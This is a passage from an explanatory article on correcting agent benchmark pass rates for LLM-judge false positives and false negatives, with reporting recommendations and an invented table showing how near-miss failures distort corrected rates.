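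The version with lookups was far better, so it had fewer wrong answers for the lenient grader to accept, but it still gained more because the grader accepted a larger share of them. Of the agent's 158 wrong answers to the hard questions, 19 passed, an FPR of 12%. The figures imply an FPR of about 4% for the version with the manual. Perhaps the better agent's mistakes were closer to the right answer.

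None of this changes Ye's conclusion, since the official gap is 33 points. But an extra 2.7 points would be enough to decide a comparison between two agents of similar quality.

### What to publish

Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a pass rate is corrected, whether the compared systems have the same error rates, and what the judge's TPR and FPR are, with intervals. He also recommends making weaker claims when TPR − FPR is low or differs between systems. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within their permitted limits, sensibly presents the uncorrected rate as its main result and uses the corrected one to check how much the judge's errors could matter.

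The most useful result to publish for each system is the full table of the judge's verdicts against human labels. The TPR, FPR and other usual scores can be calculated from its four counts, but the counts can't be recovered from those scores. SynAE's F1 and kappa, for example, are consistent with both a judge that accepts no invalid samples and one that accepts 42% of them. A small error in the pass rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate either, because false positives and false negatives can offset each other. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out and changed the pass rate by only 4 points.

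Developers should also report how they chose the labelled items and whether the labellers could see the judge's verdict. In the recommender experiment the labellers could see it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Near misses, such as a plan with one wrong cache key or a task that the agent left almost finished, need a row of their own. Here is an invented example:

| Human label | Judge answers "yes" | Judge answers "no" |
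|---|---|---|
| Valid | 96 | 4 |
| Invalid, near miss | 45 | 5 |
| Invalid, clear failure | 5 | 45 |

The two invalid rows together give an FPR of 50%. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks, but the first agent's failures are all near misses and the second's are all clear failures. The judge would pass 94% of the first agent's tasks and 70% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the overall FPR would give 96% and 44%, although the true rate for both is 70%.

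With the separate rows, a reader who knows how each agent fails can use an FPR of 90% for the first agent and 10% for the second, which gives a corrected pass rate of 70% for both. The estimate for the first agent would still be very uncertain, because this judge's TPR and FPR on near misses are only six points apart.
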